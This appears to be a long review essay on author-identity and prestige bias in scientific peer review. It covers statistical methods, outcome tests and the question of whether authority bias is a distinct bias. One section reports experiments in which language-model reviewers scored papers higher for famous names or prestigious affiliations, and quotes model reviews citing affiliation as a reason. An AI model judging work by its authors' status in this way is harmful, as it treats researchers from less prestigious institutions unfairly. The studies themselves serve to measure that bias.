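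Suppose reviewers who see names ignore them and score every paper purely on its content. One group's papers have better content on average, by 0.5 standard deviations. A researcher uses a single blind score to adjust for this difference. Within each group, the score has a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40 per cent of its variance comes from content and the rest is noise. If two papers in a group differ by one point in blind score, they therefore differ by only 0.4 points in content on average. A regression gives the blind score this weight, and so removes only part of the difference between the groups:

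0.5 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.3.

The remaining 0.3 standard deviations look like bias, although the reviewers were impartial.

Uchida corrects for the noise by using one blind score as an *instrument* for the other. An instrument, in this case, is a second measurement that shares the first one's content but not its errors. The ordinary regression calculates the weight on the blind score as

covariance(score with names, blind score 1) / variance(blind score 1).

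The noise in the first blind score inflates the denominator and makes the weight too small. The instrumented version is

covariance(score with names, blind score 2) / covariance(blind score 1, blind score 2).

The two blind reviewers worked separately, so their errors are uncorrelated and drop out of both covariances. Only the variance of the content remains in the numerator and the denominator, so the weight is 1. The adjusted gap is then 0.5 − (1 × 0.5) = 0, as it should be.

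Scores at Cosyne were noisier than in this example, with a correlation of only 0.23 between a submission's two blind scores. Using the instrument, Uchida finds that content accounts for 0.54 points of the institution gap. An ordinary regression on one blind score would have attributed only about 0.12 points to content, and most of the rest would have looked like bias.

### What reviewers believed

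To separate true beliefs from false ones, Uchida also needed to know what reviewers expected of the papers. For the 2025 conference, which had 1,003 submissions, Uchida asked reviewers to predict whether each submission would be published within five years and how many citations it would have. By then Cosyne hid names from all its reviewers. After they finished their ordinary reviews, Uchida asked each of them to review two more submissions with the names shown, for $100. For these two, reviewers also rated from 1 to 5 how engaging the talk would be, how much the author would benefit from giving it, and how much the conference would benefit from having the authors there. Of the 328 reviewers, 223 took part.

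Uchida then modelled the score from a reviewer who sees names as

score = a × (believed quality) + b × (other aims) + everything else.

The weights *a* and *b* come from the 2025 conference. Each extra point for an engaging talk, for example, went with a score 0.69 points higher. For two groups whose submissions have the same content, the gap in scores then has four parts:

- accurate inference: a × (real difference in quality)
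- inaccurate belief: a × (believed difference − real difference)
- other aims: b × (difference in how well the groups serve those aims)
- the residual, which is whatever remains.

The table applies this to the scores from the first experiment. Negative numbers are disadvantages, in points out of 10, with 90 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. The totals are a little smaller than the raw gaps because they compare applicants who are alike in other respects, such as gender and subfield.

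| Part of the gap | Students | Lower-ranked institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | −0.45 (−0.65 to −0.24) | −0.73 (−0.96 to −0.52) |
| Content | −0.17 (−0.44 to 0.05) | −0.54 (−1.02 to −0.30) |
| Accurate inference | 0.08 (−0.05 to 0.26) | 0.00 (−0.14 to 0.22) |
| Inaccurate belief | −0.13 (−0.34 to 0.04) | 0.06 (−0.19 to 0.27) |
| Other aims | −0.33 (−0.59 to −0.07) | 0.25 (−0.07 to 0.58) |
| Residual | 0.10 (−0.30 to 0.54) | −0.49 (−0.95 to 0.07) |

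Other aims explain most of the students' disadvantage, mainly because reviewers expected students to give duller talks. If the reviewers were right, they had a sensible reason to prefer senior speakers, though the conference told them to judge significance, originality, clarity and relevance. Uchida did not measure how good the talks were, so part of the disadvantage could also come from a false belief. At the conference studied in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, authors' characteristics did not consistently predict how good their talks were.

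Reviewers also seem to have underestimated students' papers. They predicted about 5 fewer citations for students' papers than for equally good papers by others, but the actual difference was about half a citation. Students' papers were also more likely to be published. However, the predictions were for submissions to the 2025 conference and the outcomes were for the 2020 one, and the gap between predicted and actual citations could easily be due to chance.

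Uchida also had raters judge from the reviewers' written comments how clear, novel and relevant each reviewer had found the submission. Reviewers seemed to find students' submissions less clear than other people's when names were visible, but not when names were hidden. As with the ratings of tables in Huber and colleagues' experiment, names may have changed how charitably reviewers read, or reviewers may have chosen a score first and then justified it.

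That second possibility is also a problem for the model. Reviewers gave their scores and predictions together, so some may have predicted a good talk because they already liked the submission. Uchida's weights would then exaggerate how much expectations about talks influenced scores.

### The unexplained part of the institution gap

The model does not explain the preference for top-20 institutions. Accurate inference contributes nothing to the estimated preference, and the other two measured causes have effects in the opposite direction. Uchida says the large residual is consistent with animus or with a preference for top institutions. But the confidence interval for the residual includes zero, and the residual can't be attributed to a particular cause because it includes everything the model left out or measured badly.

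Part of the model's residual would be deference to expertise, because Uchida asked about citations and publication but not about soundness. A reviewer who trusts a famous laboratory to have analysed its data properly might score its paper higher without expecting more citations, and the residual would include the effect of that trust. It would also include the effect of charitable reading that raised the score but not the predictions, and of any aim Uchida did not ask about, such as wanting to please a powerful colleague. Any merit that blind reviewers missed but reviewers who saw the names noticed would be in the residual too.

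Reviewers saw authors' names but not their institutions, so they had to know or guess where the authors worked. They may therefore have been responding to a well-known scientist's reputation rather than the university's. Uchida's main results hold after controlling for authors' past citations, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because citations are only a rough guide to which authors reviewers have heard of.

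The residual is also larger than the gap it is supposed to explain. Once content is taken into account, lower-ranked institutions scored only 0.19 points below top institutions, a difference that could be due to chance. The residual reaches 0.49 because reviewers for the 2025 conference slightly preferred lower-ranked institutions' submissions at equal content, so the model predicted that these would score about 0.3 points higher than top institutions'. But the actual scores came from reviewers five years earlier, who may have thought differently.

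There is some evidence that reviewers' opinions changed between the two conferences. In the second experiment, the institution gap was about half a point wider when names were hidden, the opposite of the first result. This comparison is less reliable, because reviewers chose whether to do the extra reviews and always did them last. Even so, some of the residual may be due to this change in opinion rather than to animus at either conference.

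### Judging decisions by their results

Another way to look for bias is to examine what happened to the papers after review, regardless of what reviewers believed. The economist Gary Becker proposed this *outcome test* for bank lending. If a bank demands more of Black applicants than of white ones, the Black applicants who get loans should repay them more often. Likewise, if a journal holds unknown authors to a higher standard, their accepted papers should turn out better than those of famous authors.

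However, the test can give the wrong answer when the groups differ away from the threshold, because raising the threshold affects people close to it, while the test averages over everyone above it. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, illustrate this with police searches. Suppose some white drivers have a 75 per cent chance of carrying contraband and the rest have a 1 per cent chance, while the figures for black drivers are 50 and 1 per cent. Officers search everyone with a chance of at least 10 per cent, whatever their race. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75 per cent of the time and searches of black drivers 50 per cent, so the test wrongly suggests that the officers were readier to search black drivers.

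In peer review, this problem could hide bias against unknown authors. If famous authors write more of the outstanding papers, which any journal would accept, their accepted papers will be better on average even if the journal also accepts some of their mediocre ones.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, combine the outcome test with a comparison of acceptance rates. They infer that a group faces a higher bar only if it is accepted less often *and* its accepted members do better. In one of their examples, a bank lends to anyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying. Borrowers from one group repay 71 per cent of the time and those from the other 64 per cent, so the outcome test alone would suggest that the first group faces a higher bar. But the bank also lends to the first group more often, so the combined test correctly finds no evidence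 of discrimination.

Gaebler and Goel prove that when the two comparisons agree, they are right, provided that the proportion of candidates who belong to a given group either keeps rising or keeps falling as the chance of success rises. This condition can fail if one group is easier to judge. Heesen's editor, for example, can tell good papers from bad more easily when acquaintances wrote them. At a journal that accepts most submissions, that editor would accept a smaller share of papers from acquaintances than from strangers, and the acquaintances' accepted papers would be better on average. The combined test would then indicate discrimination against acquaintances, although everyone faced the same threshold.

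Outcome tests also depend on measuring the outcome the decision-maker cares about. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, show that what counts as bias and which tests for it are valid depend on how closely decisions are tied to outcomes. An editor who wants sound papers may reject a fashionable but careless one that would have been cited hundreds of times. If unknown authors write fewer such papers, a test based on citations will mismeasure the editor's standards.

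Even a perfect outcome test would not isolate favouritism. Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, shows that comparing people exactly at the threshold can detect departures from accurate statistical discrimination. These departures include false beliefs, preferences and ignoring an informative name, so an editor who followed the rules of blind review could fail the test.

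### Borderline papers at ICLR

*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) applies a version of the combined test to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Reviewers score each paper, and then a senior researcher called an area chair decides whether to accept it. The study covers 10,416 papers from 2019 to 2025 whose average scores gave them a roughly even chance of acceptance. The area chair's judgement matters most for these papers, and their closeness to the threshold reduces the problem with averages.

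ICLR officially hid authors' names throughout this period, but at equal reviewer scores, area chairs were less likely to accept papers without an author at one of the top 25 computer science institutions. Ibrahim and colleagues split the papers in half and found a gap of 0.5 percentage points in one half and 1.6 in the other. The gap was 3.4 points among papers whose authors had posted a preprint before the decision and 0.2 points among the rest.

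The gap in the 2019–2025 data could be due to chance. When Ibrahim and colleagues randomly shuffled the institutional labels among papers from the same year, about 27 per cent of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large. The evidence from 2026 is stronger, because they had fixed their methods before collecting that year's data and found a gap of 2.8 points, which only about 3 per cent of shuffles matched.

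Compared with institutions outside the top 25, the advantage was 1.7 points for those ranked 11 to 25 but only 0.5 for the top 10. In Uchida's experiment, too, the names of applicants from institutions ranked 6 to 20 seemed to help most, and Blank found a similar pattern at the *American Economic Review*. Each of these results is imprecise, but together they fit poorly with the idea that reviewers simply defer more to more prestigious institutions.

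Ibrahim and colleagues next asked whether area chairs had set a higher bar for the less prestigious group. If so, that group's accepted papers should have done better afterwards than other accepted papers with the same scores. Its rejected papers should also have done better than other rejected papers with the same scores, because some good work would have missed the higher bar. Outcome tests can rarely include rejections. A lender, for example, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. But ICLR's rejected papers are public, and Ibrahim and colleagues could trace about 70 per cent of them to a later version.

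They used four measures for accepted papers: citations, two kinds of novelty, and how far a paper displaced earlier work in later citations. For rejected papers they added the standing of the journal or conference that eventually published them. Applying these measures to prestige, country and gender gave 27 tests. None gave statistically reliable evidence that a group accepted less often was also held to a higher bar, although ten were too unstable to interpret. The clear results on prestige pointed the other way. Accepted papers from less prestigious institutions had 0.07 standard deviations fewer citations than other accepted papers with the same scores, and rejected ones had 0.10 fewer.

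A higher bar could still exist, because a bar that produced such a small gap in acceptance would have little effect on the citations of accepted papers. Suppose area chairs accept about half of the borderline papers, and their impressions of papers with the same score follow a bell curve. A bar just high enough to produce a 1.6-point gap would make the less prestigious group's accepted papers better by only about 0.03 standard deviations of those impressions, or about 0.05 for the 3.4-point gap. The difference in citations would be even smaller, since an area chair's impression predicts citations only weakly.

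Prestige could easily hide a difference of that size, because it affects citations directly. Researchers are more likely to notice a paper from a famous laboratory, and its members can publicise it through a larger network. If this gives papers from well-known institutions an advantage of 0.10 standard deviations over equally good papers from elsewhere, and a higher bar makes the accepted papers from elsewhere 0.03 better, those papers will still be 0.07 behind in citations. Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for how widely cited the authors already were, but this may not remove the whole advantage.

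The venue where a rejected paper finally appears is not a neutral measure either. Rejected papers from less prestigious institutions ended up in lower-ranked venues than the extent of their revisions would predict. Later reviewers may have favoured prestigious authors, or those authors may have had more time and help to try again.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that area chairs learned from preprints who the authors were and treated that as evidence of quality. If the chairs gave that evidence the right weight, no group of authors would face a higher bar, though the rules of double-blind review would still forbid using it. The preprint pattern fits this explanation, because information in the manuscript itself should influence an area chair whether or not a preprint exists. But authors choose which papers to post, as they did in Zhao and colleagues' study of the same conference, and nobody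 knows which preprints the area chairs had seen.

If citations did measure quality fairly, the results would suggest that area chairs gave prestige too little weight. Papers from less prestigious institutions were cited less than others with the same scores, so a chair who wanted the most-cited papers should have accepted even fewer of them. But if citations favour prestigious authors, the results are compatible with accurate inference, exaggerated trust or favouritism. Ibrahim and colleagues think that separating these explanations would take an experiment that controls whether area chairs can identify the authors, for instance by requiring anonymous preprints.

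## Language models as reviewers

Conferences and reviewers now make wide use of language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. The conference AAAI-26 gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review, without a score (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). Many human reviewers also use the models. In an anonymous survey after the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, 91.5 per cent of reviewers who were allowed to use a language model for limited tasks said they had used one, as did 22.5 per cent of those who were forbidden to (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*).

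Models are also convenient subjects for experiments on author names. A person who has judged a paper under one name can't judge it afresh under another, but a model keeps no memory between separate requests. A researcher can therefore have it score one paper thousands of times and change only the name, though repetition doesn't make up for having too few papers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of 23,652 such reviews at about $1,380, or 6 cents each.

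### Ten papers and 402,500 responses

The largest of these experiments by number of responses is *Prestige over merit*, revised in August 2026. It used ten papers that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had published in early 2025, and attached to each paper every combination of four universities and 40 invented names that signalled gender and race. The universities were Harvard, Stanford and a less prestigious public university from each of their states. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024, judged every version 50 times, and each paper another 50 times with no author.

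As an editor, the model scored the paper from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it immediately. As a specialist reviewer, it gave a score, comments and a recommendation. A less prestigious university lowered the editor's score by 1.0 per cent and the reviewer's by 0.6 per cent, both less than one point out of 100. The average effects of gender and race were even smaller.

The researchers also estimated the effects separately by field, which meant running 65 tests. About three of those would look significant by chance even if names had no influence, so the researchers applied Holm's correction, which limits the chance of any false positive in the whole set to 5 per cent. The table shows how much a less prestigious university changed the scores.

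| Field | Papers | Editor's score | Reviewer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 4 | −0.5% | −0.5% |
| Biological sciences | 3 | −1.1% | −1.1% (not significant after correction) |
| Social sciences | 3 | −1.7% | −0.1% (not significant after correction) |

The evidence that prestige changed decisions is weaker. A less prestigious university raised the share of recommendations to reject from 6.7 to 7.2 per cent (p = 0.045 before any correction). Almost all of this increase came from the three biology papers, where the effect was not significant on its own. One result about rejection remained significant after correction. Women fared worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, by 1.6 percentage points in recommendations to reject and 0.6 per cent in reviewers' scores.

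Holm's correction accounts for the number of tests but not the number of papers. The study's margins of error allow for differences between author names but not between papers, so they apply better to these ten papers than to biology or social science as a whole. Results from *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) suggest that differences between papers could matter. Popov asked three recent models to rate the writing in four documents, changing only the name in the filename. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored one document 0.24 points out of 10 higher when the name was Chen rather than Sergey, and another 0.35 points lower. Neither name indicates academic standing, but if the effect of a university varies as much from paper to paper, three papers are far too few to represent a field.

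*Prestige over merit* reports as its headline finding that showing the model an author's identity cut recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. This depends on only 500 responses to anonymous papers, of which about 41 recommended rejection. The difference would have almost disappeared if eight of those 41 had not recommended rejection. Prestige alone can't explain the higher scores for named papers, because papers attributed to a white man at one of the less prestigious universities still scored slightly higher than papers with no author. GPT-4o-mini seems to favour papers with a named author, whereas the human reviewers of the finance paper were harsher when they saw Inoua's name than when they saw none.

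### Descriptions and real names

Zhao and colleagues used many more papers and much newer models. They analyzed human reviews at ICLR 2026 and also had five models rate 600 of the conference's submissions on its scale from 0 to 10. Each model rated each paper four times: once with no author line, and once each with an author of low, middle and high reputation. The average rating was 0.2 to 0.6 points higher with a high-reputation author than with a low-reputation one for all the models except OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

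Half a point is a larger difference for the models than for human reviewers, because the models used less of the scale. Papers that human reviewers had rated 2.7 on average received between 4.3 and 5.6 from the models, and papers rated 6.4 received between 5.7 and 6.5. The gap between poor and good papers was therefore 3.7 points for human reviewers and at most 2.2 for the models.

The experiment also tested whether reputation matters less when a reader has more of the paper, as Bayes' theorem implies if the extra pages are informative. Averaged over the five models, the score gap between high and low reputation was 0.39 points when the models received only the abstract, 0.32 when they also received the introduction, and 0.32 when they received the whole main text. The models may have extracted little from the later pages, which they received as images, or the author line may have had a roughly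 fixed effect on their scores regardless of the other text. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because Zhao and colleagues report 0.18 elsewhere for what appears to be the same combination of text and instructions that gave 0.32.

The experiment used descriptions of authors instead of real names. The high-reputation author was "a senior researcher well known in the field, with over 100,000 citations", and the low-reputation author was "a less established researcher with limited prior publications". A human reviewer who sees a name has to know, or find out, what the person has done. Here the description supplied that information, and a reviewer who is told outright that an author has published little might reasonably assume they are meant to use it. The result shows that models respond to a stated reputation, but not whether they recognise reputations from names alone.

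In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) took 330 published economics papers and replaced the authors' names with real names of leading economists, invented names or a university affiliation. Four models then rated each version for a top economics journal, from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is). The table shows the change in rating compared with the same paper with no author listed.

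| Author shown | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading male economist | 0.39 | 0.03 (n.s.) | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Leading female economist | 0.29 | −0.04 (n.s.) | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Invented man | 0.09 | −0.05 (n.s.) | 0.01 (n.s.) | 0.03 (n.s.) |
| MIT | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

(n.s. = not significant at the 5 per cent level)

GPT-4o mini raised its rating for a leading man's name by more than the 0.30 points that separated papers in the top 25 journals from papers in journals ranked 51 to 75. It again rated papers with an invented name slightly higher. The lower ratings for leading women could reflect bias against women, but Pataranutaporn and colleagues picked the top five men and the top five women, so the women may also have been less famous.

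In three of the four models, a famous person had about two to three times the effect of a famous university. This fits the idea that the strength of the cue explains much of the difference between Huber and colleagues' results and those of Nielsen and colleagues. The comparison is cleaner here because the same reviewers judged the same papers under both kinds of cue. But it is a comparison within models, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku only the university had an effect.

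### Hidden, absent and reversed effects

Some status effects are too small to change the rating a model gives. Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, tested nine models on 252 ICLR submissions, varying the authors' affiliations between eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. Ministral 8B, a small model, gave accepted papers the same rating under both kinds of university 94 per cent of the time. Vasu and colleagues then averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. This average was higher for the higher-ranked university in 69 per cent of comparisons and lower in 27 per cent. They call this a hidden bias.

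The preference for prestigious universities may be very small. If a model gives a rating of 6 a 60 per cent probability and a 7 a 40 per cent probability, it will answer 6, but its average rating is 6.40. A university that shifts one percentage point of probability to the 7 raises that average to 6.41, which counts as a win. The win rate shows that the models consistently favour prestigious universities, but not by how much. Other models changed their actual ratings more often. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated accepted papers higher under the more prestigious university in 25 per cent of comparisons and lower in 7 per cent.

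Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no effect of author affiliation. Two models with freely downloadable weights reviewed 165 submissions to ICLR 2026 with no author, a prestigious affiliation or an invented, modest-sounding one. Under these three conditions, average scores out of 10 were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 from one model and 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08 from the other. Affiliation also had no significant effect on how many of 145 planted errors the models found, much as the surgeons' names made little difference to how many errors reviewers caught in the orthopaedics paper.

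But these models barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. Human reviewers gave the clear rejections an average of 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. When the models read the text without figures, their averages for all groups of papers fell between 7.0 and 7.2. A difference of 0.05 points between universities is negligible on a ten-point scale, but it is a quarter of the 0.2-point difference between the best papers and the worst. Under ordinary instructions, the models also missed 88 per cent of the planted errors, so a famous affiliation could not have made them miss many more.

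Models can also favour people with less standing. In *Need or Reputation?* by AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), five models played a professor who could send an article, a dataset or a CV to only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to choose the person from the Global South, mainly when that person's country was poorer. Two small models, Gemma 3n and Llama 3.1 8B, preferred the Global North. The study shows that the direction of a status effect can depend on the model and the task, but it is not evidence about reviewing, because sharing an article depends on need as well as merit.

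The newest models still respond to information about who did the work. Leysen and colleagues changed only the statement about AI use in 150 submissions to ICLR 2027. All six of their AI reviewers, including Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Sonnet 5.5, gave lower average ratings to submissions with a statement that AI had done everything than to the same submissions with a statement that the authors had used no AI. Statements that AI had helped with the writing or the code made no significant difference.

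### Deference without embarrassment

A language model has no career and will never meet the author, so the kind of embarrassment Locke described can't explain why it would rate a paper higher for a famous name. The explanation must lie in its training and its instructions. The simplest possibility is that the text it learned from links famous universities with successful researchers and good papers.

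*Prestige over merit* looked for such associations by having another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, write 8,000 CVs for the invented authors. Those at the less prestigious universities were given about 37 per cent as many publications and 26 per cent as many citations as those at Harvard and Stanford. They were also much less likely to have tenure, although in reality tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. A human reviewer who relied on beliefs like these would be practising statistical discrimination, some of it inaccurate.

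However, associations alone do not explain the scores. In the CVs, 55 per cent of the men and 31 per cent of the women had tenure, a wider gap than the real figures of 54 and 41 per cent, yet gender had very little effect on the reviews. The researchers suggest that developers have trained models to avoid treating people differently by gender or race, but not by prestige. That is plausible, but a different model generated the CVs, so they show what GPT-4o-mini might associate with a name rather than what it used when reviewing.

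Some of the reviews that Vasu and colleagues collected contain an explicit argument from authority, which human referees seldom write down. One reads, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign", referring to Carnegie Mellon University. Another says that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". Such sentences are good evidence that the affiliation entered the review, but weaker evidence of how it affected the rating, since a model, like a person, can produce a reason that had little effect on the result.

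The experiments do not show that people defer for the same reasons as the models. Human reviewers have read much of the same literature and may have absorbed the same associations, but they also have friends, rivals and limited time. Embarrassment may still have contributed indirectly to the models' behaviour, because some of the people who wrote the training text may have praised eminent colleagues out of politeness, and a model could reproduce their deference without sharing their motive. The experiments do establish that a reviewer can show a status effect without social pressure at the time of the review, so a status effect in human reviewers is not in itself evidence that they were afraid to disagree.

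*Prestige over merit* argues that GPT-4o-mini made an error, because the text stayed the same when the affiliation changed, so the affiliation carried no information about it. But the model, like the reviewers of the invented orthopaedics paper, had no way to detect that the text was the same.

Deleting the author line may not be enough to make a model's review blind. Before the researchers altered the titles and abstracts of the ten papers in their study, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of them. The published versions had appeared after the model's training ended, but its training text already contained the titles and names from earlier drafts and press coverage.

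## Tests of whether authority bias is distinct

When a famous name raises a paper's score, the reviewer may be overrating the author's expertise, responding to the author's fame, or both. Most experiments on author names measure only the total effect. Authority bias is a distinct bias in peer review only if researchers could, at least in principle, tell it apart from similar biases, such as a preference for famous authors.

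### Four tests

A bias can be distinct in four ways:

1. *Definition:* no rival's definition already covers every case of it.
2. *Pattern:* it predicts results that its rivals do not.
3. *Remainder:* it still has an effect when researchers hold its rivals constant.
4. *Remedy:* some measure reduces it without reducing its rivals, or the other way round.

The definition test is the easiest to pass, because anyone can invent a category. For example, favouring authors from Vienna differs from prestige bias and confirmation bias (the tendency to favour whatever fits one's existing beliefs), but a separate name is useful only if the distinction changes what to expect or what to do.

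Authority bias passes the definition test if, for each rival, one can describe a case of authority bias without the rival and a case of the rival without authority bias.

| Rival | Authority bias without the rival | The rival without authority bias |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige bias | Trusting an obscure beetle specialist more than the specialist's record warrants | Wanting to publish a laureate while thinking the laureate knows little about the topic |
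| Affiliation or country bias | Overrating the expertise of a scholar who has no university post | Favouring graduates of one's own university without thinking them more expert |
| Halo effect | Overrating a statistician on statistics and nothing else | Trusting the data more because the prose is elegant |
| Confirmation bias | Giving up a correct view because an expert author rejects it | Accepting a weak anonymous paper because one agrees with it |
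| Favouritism towards acquaintances | Overrating an expert one has never met | Helping a friend whose work one thinks is poor |

Some of these boundaries depend on whose definitions one uses. *Bias in Peer Review of Forensic Psychiatry Publications* explains the halo effect as a reluctance to disagree with someone important, which is very close to deference to authority. The case of the statistician separates the two only if "halo effect" means that a good impression of one quality spreads to others. Country bias also overlaps with authority bias, since a reviewer who doubts a laboratory's competence because of its country is underestimating its expertise.

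### The case for lumping

Biases with different definitions may still have the same underlying cause. Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, argue this about 17 biases that psychologists have mostly studied separately. They trace all 17 to six basic beliefs combined with *belief-consistent information processing*, the tendency to seek, notice, interpret and remember information in ways that fit what one already believes. For example, people who believe that their own judgements are correct will conclude that anyone who disagrees must be biased.

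Oeberst and Imhoff do not list authority bias or the halo effect, but their account extends easily to both. A reviewer who believes that an author is an excellent scientist may look for fewer mistakes, read a vague sentence generously and dismiss a real flaw as an oversight. Oeberst and Imhoff cite research in which information about a person's credibility changed how people judged the quality of that person's statements. If the reviewer's belief is instead "this university is excellent" or "my friend is careful", the same process produces affiliation bias or favouritism. On this view, the biases named in the peer review literature involve different beliefs but arise from the same process.

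People can be biased without strong feelings or a personal stake. When asked to find out whether a stranger is an extravert, they tend to ask questions that would confirm it, although they don't care about the answer. A reviewer could therefore favour a famous author without admiring the author or hoping for anything in return.

There are two main replies. One is that a reviewer can overrate an expert while reading the paper perfectly fairly. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 60 per cent of famous authors' papers are sound, and that a favourable reading doubles the odds. The right probability after such a reading is 0.75. One reviewer wrongly believes that 75 per cent of famous authors' papers are sound, but reads without distortion:

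(0.75/0.25) × 2 = 6, a probability of 0.86.

Another reviewer has the right figure, but reads so charitably that the same evidence seems twice as strong:

(0.60/0.40) × 4 = 6, again a probability of 0.86.

Only the second reviewer is processing information in a belief-consistent way. Oeberst and Imhoff contrast their account with Bayesian updating, in which people may start from false beliefs but the same evidence means the same thing to everyone. Accurate figures about famous authors would correct the first reviewer, but the second would have to reread the paper more critically.

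The experiments on single manuscripts suggest both errors may occur. The laureate's name seemed to change how reviewers read the finance paper, whereas reviewers of the orthopaedics paper may have given it extra credit for the surgeons' names without being less careful.

The other reply concerns reviewers who disagree with a famous author. Such a reviewer believes both "this author is usually right" and "this theory is wrong", and the recipe alone does not determine which belief will guide the reading. Oeberst, Mischkowski and Imhoff (2025), in *Belief-Consistent Information Processing or Coherence-Based Reasoning*, offer a partial answer. They expect strongly held beliefs to shape how people read new information, and newly acquired beliefs to do so only if they don't conflict with older beliefs or clear evidence. If they are right, a famous name should matter least to reviewers who already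 have firm opinions about the paper's claim. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these conditions and that one earlier study seems to contradict them.

That paper also compares the proposal with a rival one by Simon and Read, who do include the halo effect. Simon and Read think that people adjust all their beliefs until they fit together, so influence can run in both directions. A reviewer who admires the author may think better of a poor paper, or may read the poor paper and think less of the author. Oeberst and colleagues warn of a "jangle fallacy", in which researchers assume that two labels for the same thing refer to different things. Peer review researchers risk this mistake whenever they report prestige bias and authority bias from the same kind of data.

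Oeberst and Imhoff propose two ways to test their theory, and both could be used on reviewers. If biases share a process, getting people to search for reasons their belief might be wrong should weaken all those biases. This technique, "consider the opposite", has already reduced several biases, including hindsight bias. If several biases rest on the same belief, people who show one of them strongly should tend to show the others.

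The correlation test would be difficult to run on reviewers because each person's susceptibility is hard to measure. If the measure of authority bias and the measure of prestige bias each had a reliability of 0.3, a perfect correlation between the two biases would appear as only

1 × √(0.3 × 0.3) = 0.3.

A researcher who ignored this would conclude that the biases were mostly separate.

### The case for splitting

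The Catalogue of Bias entry on affiliation bias distinguishes it from allegiance bias, which favours a theory or treatment, and from sponsorship bias. These distinctions would still be useful if the same mental process caused all three. A journal that suspects affiliation bias can compare acceptance rates by institution and country, as the entry recommends, but it could not tell from those rates whether its reviewers were protecting a favourite theory.

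Allegiance bias passes the tests. It can affect reviewers who don't know who wrote a paper, so it predicts a different pattern from affiliation bias, and hiding names doesn't remove it. But neither the entry's definitions nor its evidence shows how authority and prestige differ from affiliation bias. In the trial at *Functional Ecology*, one of its examples, authors from richer countries were 28 per cent more likely than those from poorer countries to be invited to revise when reviewers saw names, compared with 4 per cent when names were hidden. The extra advantage could come from assumptions about countries, trust in particular laboratories or the fame of individual authors, since all of these are related.

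A better argument for splitting would be that deference to fame and deference to expertise have different origins. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* reviews research showing that chimpanzees, children and adults all tend to copy individuals who have high status or attract others' attention. It argues that such tendencies are either innate and apply to every subject, or learned from one's culture and specific to a subject. If so, deference to fame might be an old and general habit, while deference to expertise, such as trusting a seismologist about earthquakes but not about beetles, would have to be learned. However, this research is about copying, and it doesn't show which tendency is at work when a trained scientist judges a manuscript.

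*Bias in Peer Review of Forensic Psychiatry Publications* gives some evidence that favouritism towards acquaintances is separate from authority bias. In the Australian grant research it describes, letting applicants choose their own reviewers inflated the ratings. The researchers also looked at academic rank and university, but found no other major systematic bias. In a Korean programme, evaluators favoured proposals from graduates of their own university. Authority bias would not produce either result, because an expert's reputation should also impress strangers and reviewers from other universities.

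### Separating expertise from fame

Authority bias is hardest to distinguish from prestige bias, because the most famous researchers are usually experts too. Comparing papers inside and outside an author's field could separate the two. If reviewers defer to authority, an author's name should help most when the paper's topic matches the author's expertise, whereas if they defer to prestige, the advantage should carry over to unrelated topics.

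Suppose reviewers read the same paper on earthquakes under one of four authors' names, and would give it 5 out of 10 if neither expertise nor fame mattered. If the bias toward experts and the bias toward famous authors each add 2 points, the average scores would be as follows.

| Author | Authority bias alone | Prestige bias alone |
|---|---|---|
| Famous seismologist | 7 | 7 |
| Famous botanist | 5 | 7 |
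| Little-known seismologist | 7 | 5 |
| Little-known botanist | 5 | 5 |

The famous seismologist is no help in separating the biases, yet this is the kind of author that experiments normally use. The informative comparisons are

- effect of expertise = little-known seismologist − little-known botanist
- effect of fame = famous botanist − little-known botanist.

If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, about 63 reviewers per author would detect a one-point difference 80 per cent of the time. The experiment would then need about 250 reviewers, fewer than half as many as reviewed the finance paper. However, it would need more than one manuscript to support a general conclusion.

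An effect of fame would not have to be mere admiration, because reviewers might reasonably think that a famous botanist is a careful scientist in any field. They might also find it odd for a botanist to write about earthquakes, and mark both botanists down. Researchers could reduce both problems by asking reviewers afterwards how much they thought the author knew about earthquakes. An effect of expertise would not automatically be a bias either, because relevant expertise is evidence about a paper's quality. To show authority bias, researchers would also need to know how much better the specialists' papers really are.

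Authority should also matter more when a paper's claims are hard to check. Experimenters could give the data and code behind the earthquake paper to some reviewers but not others. If reviewers rely on the seismologist's authority only for claims they can't check, the seismologist's advantage should be smaller among reviewers who have the data and code.

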